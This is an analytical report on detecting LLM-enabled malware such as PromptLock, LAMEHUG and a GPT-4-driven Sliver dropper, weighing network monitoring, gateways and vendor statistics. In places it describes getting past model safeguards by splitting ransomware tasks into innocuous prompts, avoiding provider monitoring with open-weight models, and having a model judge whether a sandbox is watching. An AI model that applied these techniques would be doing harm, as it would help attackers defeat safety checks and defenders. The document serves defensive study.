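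The timing of requests can help with detection when the malware has an unusual pattern. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that CLOSEDQUORUM, the password stealer that has four models vote on its next step, queries them one after another. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*, Talos considers blocking the providers' domains impractical because they are legitimate services. Talos instead recommends looking for the combination of an unfamiliar Windows program that contacts AI providers, similar requests to several models within a short time, and messages to Discord alongside known malware techniques such as injecting code into another process. A tool for comparing models would match the first two signs, but it would not need to inject code.

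### What encryption hides

Encryption hides a request's path and headers, as well as the key, the prompt and the reply. A related loader used an encrypted address on the same server. If the trojan did too, a monitor that couldn't decrypt the traffic would show only a connection to a Tencent server, so the imitation path would neither disguise the traffic nor help a defender detect it. A defender who could read the path could also read the malformed request, so the disguise would work mainly on someone who saw the path in a log but didn't check the rest of the request.

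Monitoring may not even reveal the server's name. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of how companies can find AI agents their staff use without permission, point to Encrypted Client Hello, a newer standard that hides the name when an encrypted connection opens. DNS lookups and IP addresses may still reveal it. But many providers use content-delivery networks, whose servers carry traffic for many unrelated sites, so an IP address alone often doesn't identify the provider. Anthropic is an exception because it publishes address ranges reserved for its API.

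Encrypted traffic still leaks information through the size and timing of its packets. Canale and Soulis cite one experiment that reconstructed 27% of a streaming assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%, and another that identified which agent had produced a traffic trace with an F1 score of 0.866. (An F1 score combines the share of targets found with the share of alerts that are correct; 1 is perfect.) Neither experiment tested malware. This kind of traffic analysis needs trained models and a place to capture traffic, and it doesn't identify the program or user responsible.

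A company can see more by decrypting traffic at a proxy, a server through which its computers reach the internet. The proxy presents its own certificate to the computer, reads the request, and encrypts it again for the destination. Laws on this vary between countries, and a company would need rules for employees' private, medical and banking traffic. Decrypting only traffic from servers, or only traffic to AI services, intrudes less on employees' privacy.

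A program that uses certificate pinning accepts only a certificate it already expects, so an inspecting proxy breaks the connection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that macOS.Gaslight, the North Korean backdoor with fake messages for AI analysis tools, used pinning on its Telegram channel. Legitimate apps do this too, and companies often exempt them from inspection. An unfamiliar program that rejects the proxy's certificate while contacting a model provider is worth investigating, though the proxy can't show what the program tried to send.

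Where traffic can be decrypted, checking the form of the request is promising. Akamai compared the malware's traffic with 151 chat-completions endpoints belonging to its customers. Although there is no formal standard for such requests, all 151 resembled the usual form. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate of exceptions is therefore below about 3 ÷ 151, or 2%, with 95% confidence, assuming Akamai's customers are typical. A detection rule also has to allow for variations, since some of the endpoints used "query" in place of "messages".

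SesameOp would pass this check, because it sent OpenAI valid requests with a working key. But the key belonged to the attackers' account, so a proxy that decrypts requests might have exposed it by comparing the key with those the victim company had issued. The same comparison would flag LAMEHUG's tokens, but also employees who use personal accounts at work, so a mismatch would need other evidence before anyone treated it as an attack. No published case describes this comparison being used against malware.

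### More AI use, more false alarms

Elastic's *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* (2025) is a public detection rule that cites LAMEHUG. It raises an alert when a scripting tool, or an unsigned program in certain folders, looks up one of more than 120 addresses connected with AI services. Its list of programs includes .pif files, which LAMEHUG used in Ukraine and which Splunk's search was likely to miss.

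The rule would probably miss both programs in this section. It excludes software in the standard Windows installation folders, where Visual Studio utilities normally are, and the false endpoint isn't on its list of addresses. It also produces many false alarms, and Elastic tags it "Noise: High". The scripting tools it monitors include Python and PowerShell, which programmers use every day to contact models.

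The number of false alarms grows with legitimate use even if the rule stays the same. Suppose one of a company's 5,000 computers is infected, and the rule detects it. If harmless scripts on 1% of the computers also contact model providers, analysts have 50 false alarms to check alongside the real alert. If the share rises to 20%, they have 1,000 false alarms to check, even though the malware is no harder to detect.

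Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, 43% of which ran two or more AI coding environments. A rule that treats any contact with a model as suspicious would therefore work poorly on programmers' computers. Exceptions for known tools reduce false alarms, but they also cover malware that runs through those tools, as QUIETVAULT did.

### The nearest thing to a measurement

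There appear to be no published detection rates for network monitoring of LLM-enabled malware in a working company. The closest figures come from Canale and Soulis, who tested their program, Agent Detector, on synthetic AI agents. Agent Detector runs on Windows computers and doesn't monitor the network from outside, but the tests are relevant to both approaches because they examine how much identifying the remote service helps detection beyond observing the program's behaviour.

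The test included 12 agents, which contacted model services and ran harmless commands, and nine ordinary workloads. Three of the ordinary workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted other services, such as a library of Python packages. The researchers ran everything on one laptop, five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights.

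Two simple rules based only on the pattern of programs and connections flagged all three twins. This was unavoidable, because a detector that ignores the destination must classify two programs with otherwise identical behaviour the same way. Agent Detector, which also checked whether the destination was a model service, flagged none of the twins and found all 12 agents in most runs.

These results are encouraging, but they overstate how well the detector would work in normal use. The researchers had corrected it after one version flagged a harmless workload and another missed four agents behind content-delivery networks, and the final figures include those same cases. Each scan also ran within seconds of an agent starting, while Agent Detector would normally scan once an hour. To identify providers on shared networks, it relied on the computer's cache of recent DNS lookups, which kept the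 provider's name for only one to five minutes, so an hourly scan could miss them.

An agent that worked intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. If it ran all day and the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would miss it only 4% of the time, because (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.04. LAMEHUG needs just two replies and a few commands, so it could easily finish between scans. Continuous logging would be better for detecting it. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule for a program that looks up a model provider and then starts a command shell, but they didn't test it. They also didn't design their detector to catch users who deliberately hide an agent, as malware authors have every reason to do.

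### An approved list or a single gateway

A company can keep an approved list of AI services for employees and block or investigate connections to any others. This is fairly cheap if the company already has a web proxy, but it has to maintain both the approved list and the catalogue that the proxy uses to identify AI services. Canale and Soulis's catalogue has 184 entries, and an early version lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges. Microsoft's commercial catalogue has over 31,000 cloud applications, but it still can't identify an application it doesn't contain.

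The list also approves each destination for everyone who can reach it, so SesameOp's connection looks acceptable if a company allows OpenAI. A company that blocks only known, unapproved AI services would let the false endpoint through because it looks like an ordinary cloud server.

With a gateway, employees' software sends every model request to a company server, which forwards it to the provider. The company then blocks all other connections to the provider. SesameOp's direct connection to OpenAI would fail and leave a log entry that is much easier to interpret, because approved software would no longer connect directly. The gateway can also hold the provider keys, leaving fewer on employees' computers to steal. If malware uses a victim's AI tool and that tool sends its requests through the gateway, the gateway can record the prompt.

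The gateway costs more to set up and run. Many programming tools need only one setting changed to use it, but some AI editors depend on their makers' own servers and may need exceptions. A gateway outage can stop every product that relies on a model. The gateway's logs may contain contracts, source code and personal data, and the keys it holds make it an attractive target. It can also cause false alarms in other detectors. An early version of Agent Detector flagged a harmless script because the script had inherited the setting for such a gateway.

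| Control | Would it stop SesameOp? | Would it stop the false endpoint? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Only if OpenAI isn't approved | Probably not | Keeping the catalogue current |
| Gateway, with direct access to providers blocked | Yes, unless an exception covers it | Probably not | Changing software; protecting keys and prompts; outages |
| All outbound connections blocked except those a machine needs | Yes, if the machine doesn't need OpenAI | Yes, if the machine doesn't need that server | Working out what each machine needs |

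The last control is the only one of the three likely to stop both programs, and it isn't specific to AI. It would be very hard to maintain on programmers' laptops, which constantly contact new services. It is practical on servers with a few fixed jobs, and a company could start there while it moves employees' AI tools to a gateway. Laptops that leave the office need the same controls on the device or through a remote connection, because the company's network can't block traffic that doesn't cross it.

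## PromptLock: whether open-weight models escape the provider's view

Providers can compare prompts and revoke keys only if the malware's requests reach them. An attacker can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it elsewhere. PromptLock, ransomware that appeared in August 2025, used a model this way. It is the best-documented example because its makers turned out to be university researchers, who published their results.

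### From ESET's alert to a New York laboratory

ESET discovered the program on VirusTotal on 25 August, named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware (ESET, 2025). ESET listed seven samples, including Windows and Linux versions. PromptLock sent hard-coded prompts to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through Ollama, a free program for running such models. The model generated scripts in the Lua programming language, which PromptLock ran to search the victim's files and then steal or encrypt them.

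ESET suspected from the start that PromptLock was a proof of concept. The function for destroying data looked unfinished, and ESET's products hadn't detected the program on any customer's computer. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, the Bitcoin address for ransom payments appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous creator, so the attackers would not have received the money.

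A team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering then told ESET that PromptLock closely resembled the team's research prototype, and ESET added this to its report on 3 September. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author on the team's paper, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during final testing. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says the prototype won't work outside a laboratory.

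ESET maintained that PromptLock was still the first known case. That was fair at the time, but a few weeks later SentinelLABS described MalTerminal, which could also get a model to generate ransomware and is probably about two years older.

### What the prototype did

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains prompts, a module for contacting a model, and an interpreter that runs the model's Lua code in memory. It has no ready-made code for encrypting or destroying the victim's files, but it does have a built-in upload routine that steals them if the model's own script for this fails. Once started, the program needs no human direction. It surveys the computer, picks out files that seem valuable, decides whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes a ransom note about them.

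After each script runs, the program also sends the log back to the model to check whether the script worked. If it didn't, the model suggests a correction and writes another version. HONESTCUE's published prompts don't include this step.

Each prompt looked like an ordinary request for one small task, and the researchers never gave the model the whole attack. They didn't use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. They avoided commercial providers partly because they expected these companies to block the requests and cancel keys or suspend accounts. The researchers didn't test this expectation, but it shows that people building such malware took provider monitoring seriously.

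The researchers tested the prototype against a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server, and a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) standing in for an industrial controller. They ran it ten times in each environment, apparently with both gpt-oss:20b and the larger gpt-oss:120b. For each run, they hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred harmless ones.

| Task | gpt-oss:120b | gpt-oss:20b |
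|---|---|---|
| Share of planted files listed | 98% | 98% |
| Share of sensitive files identified | 69% | 63% |
| Runs that read the sensitive files' contents (computer, server, controller) | 20%, 10%, 40% | 90%, 100%, 90% |
| Runs that stole files from the personal computer | 70% | 50% |
| Runs that encrypted files on the server | 90% | 80% |
| Runs that destroyed files on the controller | 100% | 90% |
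| Runs that produced a suitable ransom note | 100% | 100% |

With ten runs per cell, a gap of ten percentage points is a single run, so most differences between the models mean little. The main exception is reading the files' contents, which the larger model often refused to do because the request could expose private data. A refusal made the ransom note less personal but didn't stop the attack, because the program could still choose files by name and encrypt them.

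Raz and colleagues report conflicting results for how well the larger model chose targets on the controller. They report that it succeeded in every run, which by their definition means it found all ten sensitive files, but elsewhere they report that it found only 48% of the sensitive files. The 48% figure is probably more reliable because it is a direct count of files.

The smaller model also made mistakes in its encryption code. Only one of its eight apparently successful encryption runs followed the cipher's specification. The researchers say that an attacker could adapt the decryption program to most of these errors, but that some could leave files weakly protected or impossible to recover. Either would hurt ransomware gangs, which depend on victims believing that payment will bring their files back. Conventional ransomware avoids this problem by using encryption code that its developers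 have already tested.

Raz and colleagues estimate that a complete attack would cost about $0.70 using GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. An attack used about 23,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). That is about $30 per million tokens, which seems high for GPT-5, but the cost would be trivial for a criminal. The paper also says that smaller open-weight models could reduce the cost to zero, though this excludes hardware. The team's own experiments used a server with 500 GB of memory and two professional graphics cards.

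### What the experiment shows about detection

The generated code was different in every run, even when the prompts were the same. ESET's Anton Cherepanov similarly told CyberScoop that the traces the malware leaves may vary between runs. But the program that carries the prompts doesn't rewrite itself, so signatures can still match it. Raz said that all the major antivirus products missed the malware when his team uploaded it, but ESET now detects the samples.

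The researchers also closely monitored one run on the company server. The program encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files with little disk activity, no sustained rise in processor load, and less than 30 kilobytes of network traffic a second. They concluded that LLM-driven ransomware can avoid the heavy bursts of activity that often expose conventional ransomware.

This probably has more to do with the number of files than with the model. Any program that encrypts only nine files generates little system activity, and one that used a model to encrypt the whole disk would generate much more. The researchers' chart of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) also covered only the 15 most frequent kinds, which left out the calls that overwrote the files. The experiment shows that selective ransomware can generate little activity, but not that endpoint detection software would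 miss it. The prototype made no attempt to evade such software, and the paper reports no test against it.

Raz and colleagues recommend monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoy files, and controlling connections to language models. They also want developers to train models to detect abuse better. Decoys seem particularly suitable because PromptLock looks for files that sound valuable, so a fake password list should attract it sooner than it would attract ransomware that works through a disk in order. A decoy also works wherever the model is running, whereas controlling outbound connections has no effect on a model on the victim's own computer.

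### Where the model was running

ESET wrote that PromptLock used gpt-oss:20b "locally", and Intezer describes it as using Ollama on the infected computer, with no outbound calls. But in the paper's set-up, the model ran on a separate server. The victim machines in the tests had only 4 to 8 GB of memory, too little to hold the smaller model's 14 GB of data.

A relay on the machine running the experiments passed requests to the model's server. An analyst who had only the malware file might reasonably have concluded from the nearby address that the model was nearby too. But Cherepanov told CyberScoop that an attacker wouldn't have to install the model in the victim's network, because a tunnel to a server running Ollama would be enough.

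The term "open-weight" describes how people can obtain a model, not who can see their prompts. LAMEHUG also used an open-weight model, but accessed it through Hugging Face, which received every prompt.

| Where the open-weight model runs | Who can read the prompts | What the victim's defenders may notice | How they could cut off the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the victim's computer | Someone monitoring that computer closely | Large model files; heavy use of memory and processor | Remove or block the model software |
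| On the attacker's server | The attacker, or investigators who seize the server | Traffic to an unfamiliar server | Block the address; get the server shut down |
| On a hosting company's service, as with LAMEHUG | The hosting company | Traffic to a known AI service | Ask the company to revoke the key |

An open-weight model escapes provider monitoring only if it runs on the victim's computer or the attacker's server. A company that hosts the model, such as Hugging Face, can compare prompts, keep logs and cancel accounts just as Google can with Gemini. Its bans are less effective because a banned attacker can use the same model through another host or download it, whereas an attacker banned by Google needs another account to keep using Gemini.

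OpenAI, which made gpt-oss:20b, has even less control because it receives no requests from downloaded copies and can't recall or update them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that developers can't apply monitoring, classifiers or user bans to every copy once the weights are public. The copies do keep any training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

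### The size of a local model

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and they take up most of its file. The approximate size is:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

People who run models on their own computers often compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte. At that size, 20 billion parameters need 10 GB and 32 billion need 16 GB. Real files are often larger because some parameters are stored with more bits. Raz and colleagues report file sizes of about 14 GB for gpt-oss:20b and 65 GB for gpt-oss:120b.

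| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits each | Download at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very small model | 4 billion | 2 GB | 3 minutes |
| gpt-oss:20b | 20 billion | 10 GB | 13 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (used by LAMEHUG) | 32 billion | 16 GB | 21 minutes |
| gpt-oss:120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | 80 minutes |

PromptLock is about 10 MB, while the smaller model's file is 14 GB, roughly 1,400 times as large. Downloading the model would stand out on most office computers, and an attacker would have to transfer 14 terabytes to put it on a thousand of them. The model also has to fit in memory alongside the user's own programs. If it doesn't, the computer has to keep reading parts of it from the disk and may become almost unusable, which the user could notice without any security software.

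Speed is less of an obstacle than it seems. Without a powerful graphics card, the limit is usually how fast the computer can read the model from memory. For a model that uses all its parameters for each token, the maximum speed is roughly:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ model size

If an ordinary computer reads 50 GB a second from memory, a 16 GB model can produce about three tokens a second. That is very slow for a chatbot, but the attacker wouldn't be waiting for the replies. If LAMEHUG's two replies came to 300 tokens, the model could produce them in under two minutes. PromptLock would need far longer because it requests whole programs and has the model check them. However, gpt-oss:20b uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it runs faster than its size suggests.

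A 2 GB model would be much easier to hide than a 16 GB one, so what very small models can do matters a lot. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier. Most office computers have no such card, but the trend helps attackers on cheaper hardware too. PromptLock's 20-billion-parameter model was good at listing files and writing ransom notes but poor at encryption, which suggests that the first two tasks will move to smaller models first.

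### What defenders can still see

A model on the victim's computer leaves evidence that endpoint tools can collect, such as a large new file, the installation of Ollama or similar software, and a process that suddenly needs many gigabytes of memory. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* advises companies to treat the software that runs models as a critical asset, restrict access to its API, and watch for suspicious scripts. An inventory of this software would also help, because Ollama is more suspicious on an accountant's computer than on a programmer's.

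These clues are weaker if the victim's computer already has a model. Just as QUIETVAULT used developers' own AI tools, malware could send prompts to a model that a programmer installed for work. It would not need to download a model or install software to run it, and heavy memory use would look normal. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, describes a prototype that uses the model built into some Windows computers. Its creators wanted to avoid C2 traffic, which can reveal malware. Defenders would then have to rely on which program used the model and what that program did next, such as opening private documents.

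If the model runs on the attacker's server, the victim's computer downloads nothing large and does little extra work. But the malware has to contact that server for each new piece of code, and defenders can block it like any other C2 server. The malware also loses the cover that LAMEHUG got from using a well-known service. An attacker could rent a server from a large cloud company to look more respectable, but that company could then shut it down.

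One server may also carry the prompts and receive the stolen files, as the relay did in the New York experiments. Blocking such a server would stop both the code generation and the theft.

No provider has the prompts, but the relay stored every request and reply so that the researchers could study them. A criminal's server might keep similar records, and investigators who found and seized it could read what the malware had sent from each victim, though much later than a provider's alert would come. In the meantime, an analyst can find PromptLock's prompts in its file.

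### Models on strangers' servers

Attackers can also use a model server that somebody else has left open to the internet. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, and *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. Clark's team at the security company Sysdig could observe one such server when somebody connected an automated hacking tool to it in June 2026.

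The tool used the model to identify software on a target, match it to known flaws, and plan how to break in. It ran on its operator's side rather than on a victim's computer, so it isn't LLM-enabled malware in the strict sense. Its targets were all on private practice networks, and Clark acknowledges that the purpose may have been legitimate, although using the server without permission wasn't.

Sysdig saw all of the requests, although no commercial provider did. Because the tool sent its full instructions each time, Clark's team could reconstruct how it worked and watch the developer add new stages over several hours. The tool also requested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by name, which the Ollama server couldn't supply. Clark concluded that the developer had redirected software built to work with several providers. If so, an attacker who loses access to a commercial model may need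 to change little more than an address and a model name.

The owner of an exposed server could see as much as Sysdig did, but an owner who doesn't know the server is open probably isn't reading its logs. Clark expects such owners to see only higher compute usage and an open port. When the spying group UNC6508 installed a model on computers it had broken into, the evidence was also on the owners' machines, but nobody may have been looking for it.

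### Whether attackers will switch

Raz expects that real attackers are already building similar tools. His team argues that automation would make it worthwhile to extort smaller victims, because a gang wouldn't need skilled people for each attack.

Unit 42 was more sceptical in March 2026. It knew of no malware in real attacks that ran an AI agent locally, and still saw attackers having "significant challenges" when they tried to deploy models on victims' systems or build them into malware. Intezer similarly argues that PromptLock can't scale beyond the victim's hardware. That objection doesn't apply to a model on the attacker's server, which can serve many victims in turn.

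Quality has become a weaker reason not to switch to open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. (A closed model is available only through its developer or the developer's partners.) AISI put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

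The leading open-weight model in AISI's tests was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short cyber tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out seven months earlier. AISI considers the seven-month lag less certain because it tested only a few simulated networks and they had no active defenders. An October 2026 study in Epoch AI's collection found a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

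A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the best closed models are improving quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that in a later joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive work.

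This gap hardly matters for most LLM-enabled malware. LAMEHUG needed a short list of Windows commands and HONESTCUE needed a simple download program, both of which models have been able to write for years. The gap would matter more to an attacker who wanted the malware to find an unknown flaw or plan a long attack, but open-weight models are catching up at these tasks too. Another study in Epoch AI's collection found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per exploit.

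However, these comparisons use the best open-weight models, which are far too large for an ordinary victim's computer. They are much better evidence of what an attacker could run on a powerful server than of what malware could run on an office laptop.

Paying for API access is cheaper than running a private server, at least for small operations. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens on DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19 at its developer's advertised price. At that rate, a thousand attacks of PromptLock's length would cost about 27 cents, and even at ten times the rate, less than $3. If a private server with a suitable graphics card cost $1 an hour, it would cost $720 a month whether or not the malware used it. Somebody would also have to set it up, keep it running and replace it after a shutdown. A ransomware gang could easily afford this, as Raz and colleagues cite an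 average ransom payment of more than $2 million by 2025. For a hobbyist testing an idea like PROMPTFLUX, a provider's API is much more convenient.

The malware found since PromptLock mostly fits the argument from convenience. PROMPTSPY used Gemini, and CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA-AUTODOXER were built to use commercial services. Of the five families in Intezer's June 2026 list, Intezer describes only PromptLock as using a local model.

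This is reasonable evidence that malware rarely brings a model to the victim's computer, because a file of several gigabytes would be hard to overlook. It is much weaker evidence about models on attackers' servers, because if such a server sends only finished commands, an analyst could examine the malware thoroughly and never learn that a model wrote them.

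## Unit 42's 405 samples: how common the threat is and whether ordinary defences catch it

Any count of LLM-enabled malware will be incomplete because attackers can hide a model on a private server. In August 2026, Unit 42 published figures for the wider class of AI-enabled malware. Few of the 405 files it studied had reached its customers' computers, and it concluded that ordinary behavioural detection is enough to stop them. The study is much weaker evidence about LLM-enabled malware, because Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the files found on customers' computers as querying a model.

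### How 405 files became 12

Unit 42's analysts started with 405 hashes, each identifying one exact file. The hashes came from VirusTotal, published research, and reports by WildFire, Palo Alto Networks' sandbox for running suspicious files. A file qualified if AI played a part in how it worked, how it reached victims, or how its makers branded it.

The analysts then searched for the same hashes in data from Palo Alto Networks' customers. Cortex XDR, the company's endpoint detection software, provided records from December 2024 to June 2025, excluding test accounts. WildFire provided records of files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent for analysis between June 2024 and June 2025. Twelve of the 405 files (3%) appeared on customers' computers, and all 12 triggered alerts. Between 15 and 20 appeared in the WildFire records. Unit 42 reports that the company's products blocked every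 attempt to deliver a sample to a customer.

Most of the other files were proofs of concept. Many targeted only private network addresses or the computer they ran on, and contained detailed debugging messages that a real attacker would have removed. Companies testing their own defences submitted others, often uploading the same file several times during office hours. The rest were ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached.

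| Family found on customers' computers | Files | Link to AI, according to Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a model helped write it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app | 1 | Posed as an AI application |
| Oyster backdoor | 1 | Attackers use AI tools to write this kind of delivery code |
| Rhadamanthys password stealer | 1 | Earlier reports tied it to an AI-enabled chain of infection |
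| Fake component of a Chinese antivirus product | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-branded lures |

Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list of hashes has eight, which is the number needed to reach 12.

Once running, FunkSec behaves like conventional ransomware. It switches off Windows Defender, deletes the backup copies that Windows keeps, and replaces the desktop wallpaper with a ransom note. Its developer compiled the variants within six days in January 2025, and Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign that a model helped. That is weak evidence by itself, since a programmer can change a few lines and recompile in minutes.

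### What the 3% measures

The 3% is a share of files, not of attacks. One file, the Recipe Lister installer, appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. If researchers had uploaded another 400 proofs of concept to VirusTotal, the percentage would have halved without any change in the attacks customers faced. Unit 42 doesn't report how many computers its data covered, so readers can't calculate an infection rate from the study.

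Matching by hash probably lowers the count too, because the search would miss a version that the attacker recompiled for a new target. This matters for malware like VOLTA-AUTODOXER, whose seller builds a separate copy for each customer.

A bigger problem is that the endpoint data end in June 2025, before most of the known LLM-enabled malware came to light and 14 months before Unit 42 published the study.

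| Program | When it came to light | Could the endpoint data include it? |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | September 2025, though probably written in 2023 | Yes, but nobody has reported an attack with it |
| LAMEHUG | June 2025 | Perhaps, in the last month |
| PROMPTFLUX | June 2025 | Perhaps, in the last month, but it was unfinished |
| PromptLock | August 2025 | Unlikely |
| QUIETVAULT | August 2025 | Unlikely |
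| HONESTCUE | September 2025 | Unlikely |
| PROMPTSPY | February 2026 | Unlikely |

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group still called the use of models by running malware "nascent", so it is unsurprising that Unit 42 found no examples in data from the first half of that year.

The collection seems to include files newer than the customer data. Unit 42's examples of proof-of-concept code include AI ransomware whose ransom address comes from the first block of Bitcoin transactions. That description fits PromptLock, whose address appeared to belong to Bitcoin's creator. If PromptLock is among the 405, it counts towards the 97% that never reached a customer, even though it first appeared about two months after the endpoint data ended.

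The missing months could matter a lot because QUIETVAULT exposed the secrets of an estimated 1,700 users in August 2025. A study of the second half of 2025 could have found many more infected computers, perhaps all from this one attack.

Press coverage made the figures sound more certain. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* reported that about 97% of the samples never left a sandbox, repository or testing environment to reach a real target. Unit 42 makes the same claim in its summary, but its more careful wording is that it found no evidence of these files on a customer's computer or passing through a customer's firewall. The files could still have reached organisations that use another company's products.

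Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data-security company, reports more than 1,000 malicious programs on VirusTotal that use LLM API calls. That is over twice Unit 42's 405, although Unit 42's criteria were broader. Like Unit 42's figure, it counts files in a repository, where one developer can upload dozens of versions of a program. The count also depends on how the researchers confirmed that each file was malicious and queried a real model, since a file can contain an API key or a model's address without doing harm or querying a model.

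The short list of known cases, only a few of which involve real attacks, is still the best evidence that LLM-enabled malware is rare. The list is also incomplete, but somebody has at least examined each program on it.

### Whether twelve alerts are enough

Unit 42's conclusion about detection depends on the 12 files that reached customers. A security company can't count malware that its product missed and nobody else has identified. However, this test was slightly better than counting alerts, because the analysts searched for the hashes in records of files on customers' computers, then checked whether those files had triggered alerts. They could have found a known malicious file that the product had ignored, but they found none.

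Twelve is a small number, though. If a product misses a share m of such files, the probability that it catches all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 files, the miss rate could be as high as 22%. But eight of them are FunkSec variants that share the same code, so they are hardly separate tests. Counting each family once leaves five tests and raises the possible miss rate to 45%. Both figures assume a random sample of AI-enabled malware, but the collection contained only files that somebody had already identified. None of the 12 files apparently query a model, so the study sets no limit on the miss rate for malware that does.

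The Recipe Lister case also shows that "behavioural" can mean several things. Cortex XDR's first check didn't flag the file because it had a valid digital signature. Unit 42 credits behavioural analytics with spotting that hardly any other software at the customer came from the same signer, and that the file's contents looked almost completely random, which suggests compression or encryption. Both signs are properties of the file, and they would not help much against QUIETVAULT, a readable script that arrived in a package developers already trusted.

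The detection of FunkSec is more relevant, because its actions on a computer are the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. The study is reasonable evidence that ordinary defences can catch malware of this kind, though it covers only one vendor's customers over seven months. It also supports the view that public collections of "AI malware" consist mostly of experiments. But the 12 files don't show whether the same defences would catch commands that a model generates during an attack, as in LAMEHUG.

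### A stealer that ignored the model and a dropper that obeyed it

In March 2026, Unit 42 described two kinds of malware that queried a language model. Its researchers found both in open sources, not on customers' computers.

One was an information stealer, and Unit 42 had three nearly identical copies of it. It collects browser cookies, lists of files and details of the computer, none of which requires a model. It also sends four requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two return the name of a technique for avoiding detection or disguising data, which the stealer logs but doesn't use. Another returns a delay of one to five seconds, and the stealer waits that long. The last returns a harmless-sounding message, which the stealer attaches to the stolen data with a label marking the transmission as enhanced by an LLM.

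Unit 42 calls this "AI theater". The requests make the malware easier to notice and contribute nothing to the theft. Revoking the API key would hardly affect the stealer, which has built-in defaults for at least two of the replies. The server address in the samples was that of the infected computer itself, so the samples were probably tests. A count of programs with model calls would include all three copies, which is another reason to treat such counts with care.

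The other program was a dropper for Sliver, an open-source tool that red teams use to control computers. The dropper first collects information about the machine, including its running processes, antivirus software, network, USB devices and time since the last restart. It sends this to GPT-4, which returns a decision on whether to proceed, along with a confidence score and a reason. The dropper starts Sliver only if the decision is yes.

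In the log that Unit 42 published, the model advised against starting Sliver twice, once because the dropper had sent too little information and once because Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records activity on Windows, was present. The dropper was set to try again after each refusal.

Many droppers check for security tools, normally using a built-in list of names that an analyst can read. Unit 42 points out that leaving the choice to a model may keep defenders from learning what the malware is avoiding. The model can also combine several clues, though its results may vary between requests.

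This dropper is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's August claim that AI changes how malware is written and not how it executes, because the model's answer determines whether the payload runs. The August study lists sandbox analysis first among the methods that caught the samples, but this dropper tries to recognise sandboxes. If the model's answer is no, the sandbox records the dropper inspecting the computer and contacting OpenAI, but none of Sliver's activity. An analyst who can intercept the connection could return a yes to see the payload run.

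On a real computer, defenders can still look for suspicious behaviour before Sliver starts, when an unfamiliar program inventories the machine, contacts a model provider and logs its decisions. Endpoint detection would need to act at that point to prevent the infection. Telemetry may underestimate how often the payload runs on other computers, because the dropper tries to avoid running it on well-monitored ones.

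OpenAI could probably do more about the dropper than about the stealer. The dropper's prompt states its malicious purpose openly, unlike HONESTCUE's, so a classifier should have a good chance of recognising it. If the model refused to answer, the dropper would not get the yes it needs. This is an inference from the dropper's design, and Unit 42 doesn't report whether OpenAI took any action.

### The missing independent test

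There appears to be no published independent test of endpoint products on LLM-enabled malware, and the evidence from individual cases is thin. The antivirus products that missed PromptLock on VirusTotal only scanned a file, so their misses don't show whether a full endpoint product would have stopped the encryption. StepSecurity's product flagged QUIETVAULT's connections, but the researcher who ran the test already knew the package was malicious. Splunk published searches for detecting LAMEHUG but didn't measure how many attacks they would catch.

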